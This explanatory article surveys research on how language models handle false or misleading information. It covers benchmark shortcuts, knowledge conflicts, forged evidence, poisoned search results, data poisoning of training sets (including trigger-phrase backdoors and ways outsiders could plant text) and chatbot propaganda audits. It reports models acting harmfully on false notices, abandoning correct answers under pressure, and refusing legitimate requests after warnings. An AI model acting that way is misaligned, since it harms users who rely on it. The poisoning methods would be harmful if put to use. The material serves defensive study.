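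Researchers responded to the claim-only shortcut with better training methods. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training examples in which a give-away phrase appeared with an unexpected label. This raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs from 58.3% to 61.6% but lowered it on ordinary claims by 1.6 points. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) describes a stronger method, which trains a claim-only model alongside the main one. The main model gains little from examples that the claim alone settles, so it has to learn from the evidence. According to figures collected in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), this method raised accuracy on the symmetric test from 56.5% to 66.3%, while accuracy on ordinary claims fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, so the ordinary test alone would have ranked the better fact-checker lower.

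*FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to FEVER that adds tables to the evidence, took steps to limit such shortcuts from the start. Its first system scored 0.18. A low score on a carefully built test can be more useful than a high one on a test with shortcuts, because it leaves room to measure real improvement.

TruthfulQA showed that larger models were not necessarily more truthful, a problem that ordinary benchmarks were likely to miss. Larger models did better on most tests at the time, so a developer might have expected them to give fewer false answers too. Lin and colleagues argued that fine-tuning models with goals other than imitating web text was more promising than making them larger. Their paper reports early results for newer models from several companies, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, and WebGPT, which could search the web. The new techniques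 improved scores on the benchmark, but all of these models remained well below the human score.

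## What does a model do when a text contradicts what it has learned?

The early benchmarks mostly gave a model one claim or question at a time. In ordinary use, a model also reads earlier messages, documents and search results, and some of these contradict what it learned in training. This is called a knowledge conflict, a term that also covers contradictions within the context, such as between two web pages. The model may have learned a fact that is now outdated, or the text it reads may be false.

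### How far a belief should move

Suppose a model gives a fact a probability of 0.9, and a source that is right 80% of the time denies it. The source would deny a true fact with probability 0.2 and a false one with probability 0.8. Bayes' theorem then gives the new odds that the fact is true:

$$\text{new odds} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 2.25.$$

Odds of 2.25 to 1 equal a probability of 0.69, so the model should keep its answer but with less confidence. A single denial should change the answer only if the source is right more than 90% of the time.

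Each further independent denial divides the odds by four. After three denials, the probability that the fact is true is 0.12, and the model should change its answer. But if the second and third sources merely copied the first, they would have denied the fact whether or not it was true, so the probability should stay at 0.69. A model that counts copies as independent sources is easy to mislead, because anyone can reprint a false page.

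Readers often can't tell whether pages are copies. Suppose three denials are equally likely to be independent or to all repeat one source. The probability of seeing all three is then $0.5(0.2) + 0.5(0.2^3) = 0.104$ if the fact is true and $0.5(0.8) + 0.5(0.8^3) = 0.656$ if it is false, which lowers the belief to 0.59. With eight denials, the belief should fall only to 0.65, because eight independent sources of this quality would all deny a false fact just 17% of the time, so their agreement suggests copying.

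Evidence should not change a model's belief in a claim if somebody would have produced that evidence whether or not the claim was true. This applies to a forged document and to a set of true statements that somebody picked because they support one side.

Few studies measure probabilities like these. Most record only whether a model's answer changes, but this can still show whether models respond more to good evidence than to bad.

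### A falsehood earlier in the conversation

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MisinfoBench*, tested 16 models with 2,000 false passages, each paired with a question. Some of the questions have a false premise, such as why giraffes can hunt birds and monkeys in trees. Others are sound, but the passage gives a wrong answer. The researchers asked the models the false-premise questions directly. They also inserted the passages into long conversations about programming or academic life and asked the questions later. In a third test, they gave the model the passage with the question and told it to answer from the passage.

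| Model | Rejects a false question on its own | Rejects it after a misleading conversation | Answers a sound question correctly after a misleading conversation | Answers a sound question correctly when told to use false material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 38% | 33% | 19% |
| Qwen2 72B | 97% | 40% | 33% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 95% | 96% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 85% | 85% | 32% |

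Llama 3.1 70B rejected nearly all the false questions when they were asked on their own, so it had the knowledge it needed. But an unsupported passage mentioned in passing made it accept most of them. Greater size did not help, since both the 70B and 8B versions scored 38% after a misleading conversation.

The length of the conversation mattered too. Two smaller models did worst in conversations of about ten rounds and recovered after about 23. Yang and colleagues suggest that later text displaces the falsehood. They recommend training models to handle misleading context but did not test a remedy.

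GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, and its grades agreed closely with those of human experts. The scores published for another judge, Qwen2 72B, are identical to GPT-4o's to the last decimal for all five models on all seven of the benchmark's tasks. Two independent judges would be very unlikely to produce identical scores, so the table is not evidence that they agreed. If GPT-4o favoured its own answers, its score of 95% may be too high, but that bias can't explain a score as low as its 10%.

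### Gullibility or obedience?

In the test where GPT-4o scored 10%, the prompt included the instruction "Please answer the question based on the reference materials". One set of materials swapped the definitions of stocks and bonds. GPT-4o usually repeated such errors, but it answered correctly 96% of the time when passages from the same collection appeared in a conversation, so it had probably learned most of the correct answers. The main difference between the two tests was the instruction, so the low score is better evidence that GPT-4o follows instructions than that it is easily misled by false text.

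A model can be right to follow an instruction to answer from a false text. Someone who asks what a document says about bonds wants the document's account, even if it is wrong. Schuster and colleagues' test for fact-checking systems marked a system right for judging a claim by a passage that was false in the real world. MisinfoBench made the opposite choice, so a model could pass one test and fail the other by doing the same thing. The most helpful answer would give the document's account and add that it is mistaken, which the instruction does not forbid. Without that warning, the answer would still mislead a reader who trusts the document.

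Results on absurd questions also fit this explanation. When told to answer such questions from fabricated material, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B never refused, while Qwen2 0.5B refused 24% of the time. The small model is unlikely to know more about the subject than the larger ones, but it may well be worse at following instructions.

Obedience causes more trouble when a model can act. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices about payments, passwords and practical arrangements, each paired with a genuine one. The models rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a user's request to act on it, with simulated tools for doing so. When they had rated a false notice 3 or lower, they still took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average when the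 researchers left out the rating step, so being asked to judge the notice evidently made the models more careful.

The simplest remedy was a warning in advance that notices might be misleading. It significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, but sometimes at a high price:

| Model | Harmful actions without warning | With warning | Legitimate actions without warning | With warning |
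|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Gemini was the safest model even before the warning, but the warning stopped more of its legitimate actions than its harmful ones. Kanaan and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on examples of false notices paired with refusals and genuine notices paired with the requested action. This training reduced harmful actions in response to real attacks the models had not seen, but it helped less when the models did not rate the message first.

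### Is resistance bought with stubbornness?

In a 2025 study, Tan and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions about academic knowledge and safety, then had a simulated user argue against each model's first answer for three rounds. The user argued for a wrong answer when the model had been right and for the right answer when it had been wrong. GPT-4o was harder than Llama 3.1 8B both to mislead and to correct, so its resistance to misleading arguments might only reflect a general tendency to keep its first answer.

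The table also shows three attempts to improve Llama 3.1 8B. One was a prompt telling it to be cautious and critical. The other two used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make it more likely to produce the better one.

| Model | Corrections accepted (knowledge) | Falsehoods accepted (knowledge) | Corrections accepted (safety) | Falsehoods accepted (safety) |
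|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 51% | 26% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 97% | 72% | 94% |
| Llama, told to be cautious | 99% | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Llama, trained only to resist | 14% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama, trained to resist and to accept | 89% | 74% | 70% | 14% |

On knowledge questions, GPT-4o's acceptance rate was 13 points lower than Llama's for corrections and 46 points lower for falsehoods. A general tendency to reject contradicting text would have lowered both rates by similar amounts, so most of the difference came from GPT-4o being better at telling corrections from falsehoods. On safety questions, GPT-4o does seem to have this tendency, since it rejected about three quarters of valid corrections. The comparison is imperfect because each model received corrections only on questions it had got wrong, and GPT-4o's mistakes were probably on harder questions.

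Tan and colleagues also report that GPT-4o answered only 27% of knowledge questions correctly after seeing misleading arguments. It had already gotten 44% of the questions wrong before it saw the arguments, so it kept about half of its right answers.

The simulated user always disagreed with the model's first answer, so the disagreement carried no information about who was right, but it often changed the model's answer anyway. When the user stated a wrong answer without any argument, seven open models abandoned 76% of their right answers on average. Adding supposed evidence lowered this slightly, to 74%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rate was 32% without evidence and 41% with it. These stronger models thus gave more weight to arguments than to bare assertions, which is sensible in general but harmful when the argument is false. Newer versions of the open models also tended to abandon right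 answers more often. On knowledge questions, the rate rose from 68% for Qwen2 7B to 90% for Qwen2.5 7B.

Training Llama only to resist falsehoods made it almost impossible to correct. Training it both to resist falsehoods and to accept corrections reduced its rate of accepting falsehoods on safety questions by 80 percentage points, and it still accepted almost as many corrections as before. The gain was much smaller on knowledge questions. One likely reason is that Llama had initially answered only 37% of these correctly, compared with 72% of the safety questions. Learning to check a user's claim against what it knows doesn't help a model much when it doesn't know the answer. The test questions also came from the same two collections as the training questions, and the user made the same kinds of argument, so the method may work less well in open conversation.

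### Fabricated evidence

A false claim without evidence gives a model little reason to abandon what it has learned. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested false claims backed by forged evidence. They had GPT-4.1 distort real news articles into false claims and invent supporting material, such as expert statements and leaked reports. In separate roles, GPT-4.1 then checked this material for conflicts with well-known facts and rewrote it to remove them. The resulting benchmark, MisBelief, has 4,800 items. Seven models, counting one that ran both with and without reasoning, rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5.

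These are the average ratings for the hardest claims, which distort the original article only subtly:

| Evidence shown | GPT-5 | Qwen-turbo with reasoning | Qwen-turbo without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.94 | 2.03 | 2.09 |
| First draft | 1.72 | 2.15 | 2.23 |
| After one rewrite | 3.57 | 3.71 | 3.08 |
| After three rewrites | 3.91 | 4.05 | 3.36 |

Crude evidence made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical, so it did not accept everything it read. But after a single rewrite, its average rating was on the believing side of the scale. Wan and colleagues report that ratings rose by 93% on average across the models. Percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1, but GPT-5's rise from 1.94 to 3.91 covers half the available range.

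Reasoning made Qwen-turbo more likely to accept forged evidence. In tests by Zaremba and colleagues, longer reasoning had helped OpenAI's models ignore planted instructions, but forged evidence is harder to dismiss because it is internally consistent. Wan and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model elaborates on the premises it is given and gives too little weight to what it learned in training.

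Some of this rise in belief may be reasonable. The claims concern details of news stories that a model often can't know, and human experts judged 89.5% of the forged evidence credible. A reader with no other information should believe a claim more after seeing credible evidence for it. Showing that the models judge badly would require comparing these ratings with ratings for true claims backed by honest evidence, but the main results cover only false claims.

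When Wan and colleagues asked for advice on 800 questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, forged evidence changed GPT-5's recommendation in 29% of cases. Some of the new recommendations were riskier, such as telling the user to act at once instead of waiting for confirmation.

One proposed remedy is to have another model read the evidence first and add a note about its deceptive purpose. When GPT-4.1 wrote the notes, GPT-5's rating for the hardest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81, which undid a little over half of the rise. But GPT-4.1 had also written the evidence, so it may have been unusually good at spotting its own methods. When Qwen2.5 72B wrote the notes, the rating fell only to 3.51.

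The notes might also make models distrust honest evidence. To show that intent is detectable, Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the purpose of the forged evidence, and it recognised about 99% as supporting the claim. But honest evidence also supports a claim, so a note that calls all supporting evidence deceptive would make models distrust true claims too, much as the advance warning made Gemini turn down genuine requests.

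### One falsehood on many pages

A model with a search tool can look for evidence itself, but some of what it finds may be false. According to *DRNOISE* (2026), a single false document often misled GPT-5.4 on research tasks. When the document looked like a review in a trade publication, GPT-5.4 adopted its false answer in 84% of the tasks it had solved without the document. When the same claim came from a hedged, anonymous forum post, GPT-5.4 adopted it in 54% of those tasks.

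The direction is right, since a forum post deserves less trust, but the effect is still far too large. If such posts were right 60% of the time, one of them should lower a belief of 0.9 only to 0.86. GPT-5.4 may not have held the right answer very firmly, though, because it had to work it out from several records, whereas the false document stated its answer outright. In all 68 tasks where it switched to the false answer, it had found at least one record that supported the right answer, but it had found every record it needed in only ten.

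Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, tested whether repeating the falsehood makes matters worse. They had models answer multi-step questions by searching a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, they had identified a passage that stated the answer. They left that passage in place and added up to eight paraphrases of one false claim. Each model could search four times and saw three passages per search.

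Given one false passage, models from the Qwen2.5 family and an agent called Search-R1 got wrong 29–48% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. With eight false passages, the share was 58–73% across a wider range of models. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did no better than the 7-billion-parameter version. Both ranges count only the questions that the models answered correctly with the unaltered collection, which were 17–26% of the total.

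Much of the damage came from the copies crowding the right passage out of the search results, rather than from models counting copies as independent sources, as in the Bayesian example. With one false passage in the collection, the models found the right passage for 53–72% of the questions they had originally answered correctly. With eight, they found it for only 20–31%. The models also often stopped searching once they had read a plausible answer.

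When a model found the right passage, eight copies misled it in 25–34% of cases and one copy in 27–39%, so the number of copies hardly mattered. But the searches that still found the right passage against eight copies may have been for easier questions, which would make eight copies seem less misleading than they are. When the right passage was missing, eight copies misled the models more often than one did, so the models may still have treated copies as additional evidence. Yang, Zeng and Li cite another 2026 study, *Evidence Laundering*, which found that research agents treat paraphrased copies as independent support.

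Other results on repetition are mixed. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested Google's Gemini Deep Research and two other systems that write long reports. False documents beyond the first had little further influence on their conclusions. Such systems may read so widely that a few false documents make up only a small part of what they see, whereas the models in the *EchoSpec* experiment saw at most twelve passages. A brief news item, Daily News' *EchoNet Benchmark Tests 9 Open LLMs on Spotting Misinformation in Agentic Search*, reports a result closer to that of Yang, Zeng and Li. When several fake pages sharing one falsehood surrounded a real source, the average accuracy of nine open models fell by 22 points.

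Most of the defences that Yang, Zeng and Li tried on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model failed. Without any defence, eight paraphrased copies of a falsehood overturned 59% of the model's right answers. The figure was 61% with a cautionary prompt and 63% when near-duplicates were removed, probably because the paraphrases differed too much in wording to be caught. A filter called TrustRAG, which looks for clusters of similar passages, reduced it to 23%. But the model still answered only 9% of all questions correctly, because removing a falsehood does not give the model the right passage.

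They therefore trained the model to keep searching. It first learned from examples in which a larger model, with hints about where to look, searched past the false passages and found the right one. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward for right answers and a penalty for wrong ones. The usual reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can never do worse than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ and abstaining scores 0, answering pays only when

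$$p - (1-p)\lambda > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

where $p$ is the probability of being right.

| Qwen2.5 7B, with eight false copies | Right answers overturned | Right passage found | All questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59% | 7% | 6% |
| TrustRAG | 23% | 11% | 9% |
| New training | 29% | 26% | 17% |
| New training and TrustRAG | 13% | 29% | 19% |

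The trained model also did well with two search methods not used in its training. It was still poor at recognising when it lacked evidence. It declined to answer 38% of questions when the researchers had deleted the right passage, but also 28% when they had left it in place. The penalty may have been too small to encourage much more caution. With $\lambda$ set at 0.1, a guess is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 9% chance of being right.

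### True statements that mislead

Checking each sentence for accuracy does not protect a model against a misleading text in which every sentence is true. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) took 1,090 rumours from six events discussed on Twitter. For each rumour, they had GPT-4.1 mini select true fragments of information and arrange them into a series of posts that suggested the rumour without asserting it. They then asked 14 models whether the posts supported the rumour.

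Twelve of the models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. One series about the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* mentioned that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was there when the attack began, and later mentioned that he had died. A model inferred that he was the first victim, which neither statement establishes. In another case, a count of 13 people appeared next to reports about hostages in a Sydney café, and a model took it to be the number of hostages.

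Careful arrangement raised acceptance of the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours from 27% with a single prompt to 77% with the full procedure, in which GPT-4.1 mini selected, ordered and revised the material in separate roles. In Bayesian terms, the models treated the posts as if they were an ordinary sample of what people were reporting. But if somebody can assemble a suggestive series as easily for a false rumour as for a true one, the series is not evidence for either.

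The acceptance rate measures how often the models accepted a claim that no single post established. It does not measure how often they ended up believing something false, because a rumour can turn out to be true. Some of these inferences were more reasonable than others. For example, one series about the Germanwings crash reported that radar contact had been lost and gave a time of 9:39, and many human readers would connect the two.

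Acceptance stayed above 50% even when Hu and colleagues took a majority vote of five runs of the same model, or had another model review the five reports alongside the posts. The five runs read the same posts and tended to fill the gaps in the same way, so their agreement added little evidence.

Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim and warns the model if none does. Across four models, it improved the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points on a mix of rumours and ordinary claims. It works best for simple claims, such as those about a number or a name. Many valid conclusions, like FEVER's claim about the Rodney King riots, require two sources. No single post directly supports such a conclusion, so the monitor can't distinguish a sound inference from a false connection.

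## What happens when the sources themselves are contaminated?

A model can weigh evidence sensibly and still answer wrongly if most of what it has read on a subject is false. False material can reach a model through its training data or through pages that a search tool fetches. False training data can change the model's parametric knowledge, which affects every user until the developer retrains the model. A false page affects only the answers for which the model reads it, but it can do so as soon as the search tool finds it.

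### Getting false material into training data

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change what a model learns. Early research mostly assumed that an attacker could already edit the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) examined whether an outsider could do so.

Carlini and colleagues studied ten large image collections, most of them with captions. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the makers of such collections often publish only a list of web addresses, and users download the images themselves, sometimes years later. By then, some website names have expired and passed to new owners, who can change what the old addresses contain. The researchers estimated that someone could have controlled at least 0.01% of each collection for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images,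 that is roughly 40,000 images.

Altering a small fraction of a training set could be enough to do damage. When researchers altered 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it, the model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials. This result concerns images, so it doesn't show how many pages it would take to teach a language model a false fact.

Wikipedia is a common source of text for language models. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a snapshot made before the repair keeps the false version. In 2022, Wikipedia made these snapshots at predictable times, so an attacker could have edited an article just before it was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that false edits to 6.5% of English articles could have ended up in a snapshot, with a median of 8.2% for the other languages they analysed.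 Their estimates used cautious assumptions about timing but ignored bans and limits on rapid editing, which would make the real share much lower. They did not edit any articles themselves. They also found no sign that anyone had exploited expired web addresses in the two image collections they checked.

For image collections distributed as lists of web addresses, one proposed defense is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file changes at all, so a download program can discard any image that no longer matches. Six of the ten collections adopted hashes. Most changes are harmless, such as a website resizing its pictures, but the check discards those images too. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, so a strict check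 would discard more than 60% of the available images.

One proposed defense for Wikipedia is to copy the articles into each snapshot in random order. If moderators take $\Delta$ to undo a false edit and the copying takes $T$, the probability that the edit gets into the snapshot is about $\Delta/T$. With an average of 2.5 hours for repairs and 24 hours for copying, that is about 10%, provided the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit. Another option is to hold each snapshot back and apply the moderators' later repairs before releasing it.

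These defences detect or undo changes. They offer little protection against a page that was false from the start and that nobody corrects.

### How much poisoned text does a larger model need?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed amount of poisoned text affects larger models as much as smaller ones, at least for one kind of behaviour, even though larger models train on more text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the ordinary text. These documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

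A likely reason is that the trigger phrase appeared only in the poisoned documents, so nothing in the clean text contradicted what the model learned from them. Thousands of true statements may contradict a false claim about a famous person, so the ratio of true to false statements should matter more for facts than for trigger phrases. If so, false facts would be easiest to plant about obscure subjects. Souly and colleagues did not test this.

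The share of poisoned text does matter for a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies what happens when a share $\epsilon$ of the training tokens is corrupt. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text is roughly

$$\Delta(\epsilon) \approx C\,\epsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how far its training has progressed. A few hundred documents in a huge dataset could therefore plant a specific response without a noticeable loss of general quality, so ordinary tests might not reveal it.

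In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in the comment sections of ordinary websites would reach a training set. They added the text to saved copies of pages, so they posted nothing online. Of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. About 72% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages carrying them then passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates mean that planted text would get through on about 0.13% of all pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. But someone choosing pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to place 250 documents.

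They then trained models on planted text that praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The table shows how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the praised company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, a far larger share than in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

| Model size | After pretraining, clean data | After pretraining, planted text | After instruction tuning, clean data | After instruction tuning, planted text |
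|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

Instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, used only clean examples and removed most of the effect, especially in the larger model. This is encouraging, but both models are tiny by 2026 standards, and a preference between companies may be easier to remove than a false fact.

Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed odd-looking planted strings but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims that read like ordinary opinion. They suggest removing comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in.

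Governments can also influence training data by controlling what their countries' media publish. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) present six studies of this effect in *State media control influences large language models*. They found that models' answers are more favourable to governments when people ask in the language of a country with tighter media control. The evidence comes from models in real use, but the influence comes from ordinary state media and doesn't require anyone to target the models.

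The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, probably targets language models. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and DFRLab judges in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that its operators almost certainly intend to shape models' answers. DFRLab found the network's content in Common Crawl and reports signs that models have learned from it. Presence in Common Crawl alone would be weaker evidence of such learning, because developers filter out most Common Crawl pages before training.

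### Are state-backed sites shaping chatbot answers?

Alarm about the Pravda network began with an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025, it asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread. According to Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*, the chatbots repeated the claims in 34% of answers, debunked them in 48% and gave no real response in 18%. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports a similar repetition rate, 32%, for a July 2024 audit of claims from another Russian operation. Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, which sells AI companies data for blocking such claims and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

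*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports that chatbots supported false claims much less often than NewsGuard found. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 prompts repeatedly to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard. Even if all 21 answers had been responses to those five prompts, the rate for those prompts would have been 21 out of 160, or 13%. NewsGuard tested a wider range of chatbots, which may explain part of the gap.

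The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its coding rules, and for confusing claims that a chatbot repeated with claims that it flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard did have a separate category for debunked claims, so any confusion probably affected only borderline answers. Without the coding rules, outsiders can't check how many borderline answers there were.

They attribute most of the failures to data voids, subjects on which few reliable pages exist. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site came from narrow prompts, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. If the citations had been spread evenly across the 13 prompts, those three would have accounted for about eight. But nearly all the citations came from Copilot, and three prompts are a small sample. Tests in other languages also fit the explanation. Sadeghi describes chatbots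 as especially prone to citing Pravda sites in languages with little reliable online coverage, such as Gaelic and Finnish.

Manipulation can itself create a data void, however. In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a missile strike in Ukraine had killed a Danish pilot and instructor named Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military denied that he existed. Until somebody debunked the story, no reliable page about his death could exist, so the people who invented him also created the void. Several chatbots repeated their story.

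The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test that covered only subjects of this kind. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers on contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70% of them, often with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all 128 answers and Mistral in about 34%. When the researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Auditors who ask each question only once would miss this variation.

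Blocking known propaganda sites may help less than hoped. In a further test on Claude, an exclusion list of 191 sites cut the answers that drew on those sites from 30 out of 34 to one. But 10 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to show any effect. Sadeghi describes a similar case from May 2025, when some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but repeated the same claims from other propaganda outlets.

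The largest audit suggests that chatbots seldom repeat Russian propaganda. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models to 6,000 questions, which were generated from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions based on propaganda agreed with its narratives, and the rate was lower for questions based on ordinary news.

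InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises an audit by the think tank Demos of 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported claims made by a single Russian organisation under European Union sanctions, and 52% rebutted them directly.

| Audit | Questions about | Answers supporting the claim |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 34% |
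| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Kremlin claims, mostly narrow ones | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Propaganda themes and ordinary news | Under 10% |

The choice of questions probably explains much of this spread. Suppose that 1% of users' questions fall into data voids, that a chatbot supports a false claim in 30% of those cases, and that it does so in 0.5% of all others. The overall rate is then

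$$0.01 \times 0.30 + 0.99 \times 0.005 \approx 0.8\%.$$

An audit of data voids would accurately report a rate of 30%, while an audit of everyday questions would accurately report less than 1%. The share of users' questions that fall into data voids is uncertain, which is one reason *LLMs grooming or data voids?* calls on AI companies to publish aggregate data on how people use their chatbots.

*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, reports that major AI platforms cite propaganda in most of their answers about international conflicts. But a chatbot can cite a state outlet to rebut it, so citation counts don't show how often users receive a false answer.

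### Will models write the propaganda?

Propaganda campaigns also use models as writers. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measures how readily models help. It draws on more than 2,100 information operations (coordinated attempts by one state to influence public opinion in another). Each week, an automated system collects about a million items from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, picks out harmful claims and samples 50 new ones. The researchers then ask models without web search to write social media posts promoting each claim, using four prompts that range from a plain request to an elaborate invented role.

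A model's integrity score is the share of its responses that neither preserve the claim nor make it more harmful. In July 2026, the scores of 17 models ranged from 9.3% to 91.0%. Quelle and colleagues also requested posts about uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and about well-documented facts critical of China. The results for six of the models show why a high score can mislead:

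| Model | Integrity score | Wrote posts on uncontroversial facts | Wrote posts on facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.8% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 74.7% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.4% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B | 9.3% | 96% | 98% |

Part of Haiku's high score comes from general caution about political posts. Kimi and DeepSeek seem to avoid criticism of China whether or not it is true, and Kimi's provider blocked 55 of the 200 requests on that subject before they reached the model. Ministral 14B wrote almost anything it was asked to, and in 62% of its responses it made the claim worse, for example by inventing details. Since a campaign can choose its model, the lowest scores are a better guide than the average to how much propaganda models could produce.

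The test uses new claims each week, which prevents developers from training models on them in advance but makes versions harder to compare. Opus 5 preserved or amplified the claim in 13% of its responses, compared with about 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The newest models had been tested on only about a week of claims, so some of the difference may come from which claims were used. The test covers only English. It excludes only claims that a fact-checking model rated true, so it also counts help with claims that nobody has shown to be false.

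### When models read what models wrote

Once model-written articles are online, other models can use them to write new ones, so an error might spread even if nobody promotes it. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) tested this in an October 2026 simulation with four production models: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. Each model ran its own small community, in which two writers produced short news articles over five rounds. The simulation used 12 test facts, such as where NASA had held a briefing, each paired with a false version.

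Each writer received 12 texts, of which six always gave the false version and two always gave the true one. From the third round, Liu split each community into two branches. In one, two of the other four texts were articles that the branch's writers had just produced. In the other, outside material replaced those articles, so any difference between the branches came from reusing generated articles.

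The table shows how many fifth-round articles stated the complete false claim and how many endorsed it. Each model wrote 24 articles per branch.

| Writer | False claim present, outside material | False claim present, returned articles | Endorsed, outside material | Endorsed, returned articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 24 | 24 | 3 | 6 |
| GLM | 22 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen | 22 | 23 | 4 | 3 |
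| Kimi | 17 | 23 | 8 | 2 |
| All (of 96) | 85 | 92 | 22 | 14 |

Returning the articles raised the presence of false claims by 7.3 percentage points but lowered endorsement by 8.3 points. Writers tended to turn a false statement into a report of what others believed. One article on the briefing, which took place in Washington, said "Most community posts place the event in Houston". This wording is more cautious than asserting the error, but it still passes the wrong city on to the next writer.

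The average depends heavily on one model, since Kimi accounts for six of the seven additional articles containing a false claim. The other models could hardly get worse, because most of the supplied material was false and nearly all their articles already contained the error. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about communities with mostly accurate sources. It also did not change any model's weights, so the errors persisted only through the context.

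Liu then tried to keep false claims out of new articles by editing the false detail out of earlier ones. For instance, "Houston" became "one location", while the rest of the article stayed the same. On the 12 test facts, this had almost no effect. Without the edits, 35 of 48 new articles contained the false claim without rejecting it, and with them 36 did. In a repeat, the figure was 36 with and without the edits. The outside material still contained the false detail, so writers could take it from there. The experiment was also a weak test of the edits, because fewer than half of the earlier articles contained a detail that the study's rules allowed Liu to remove.

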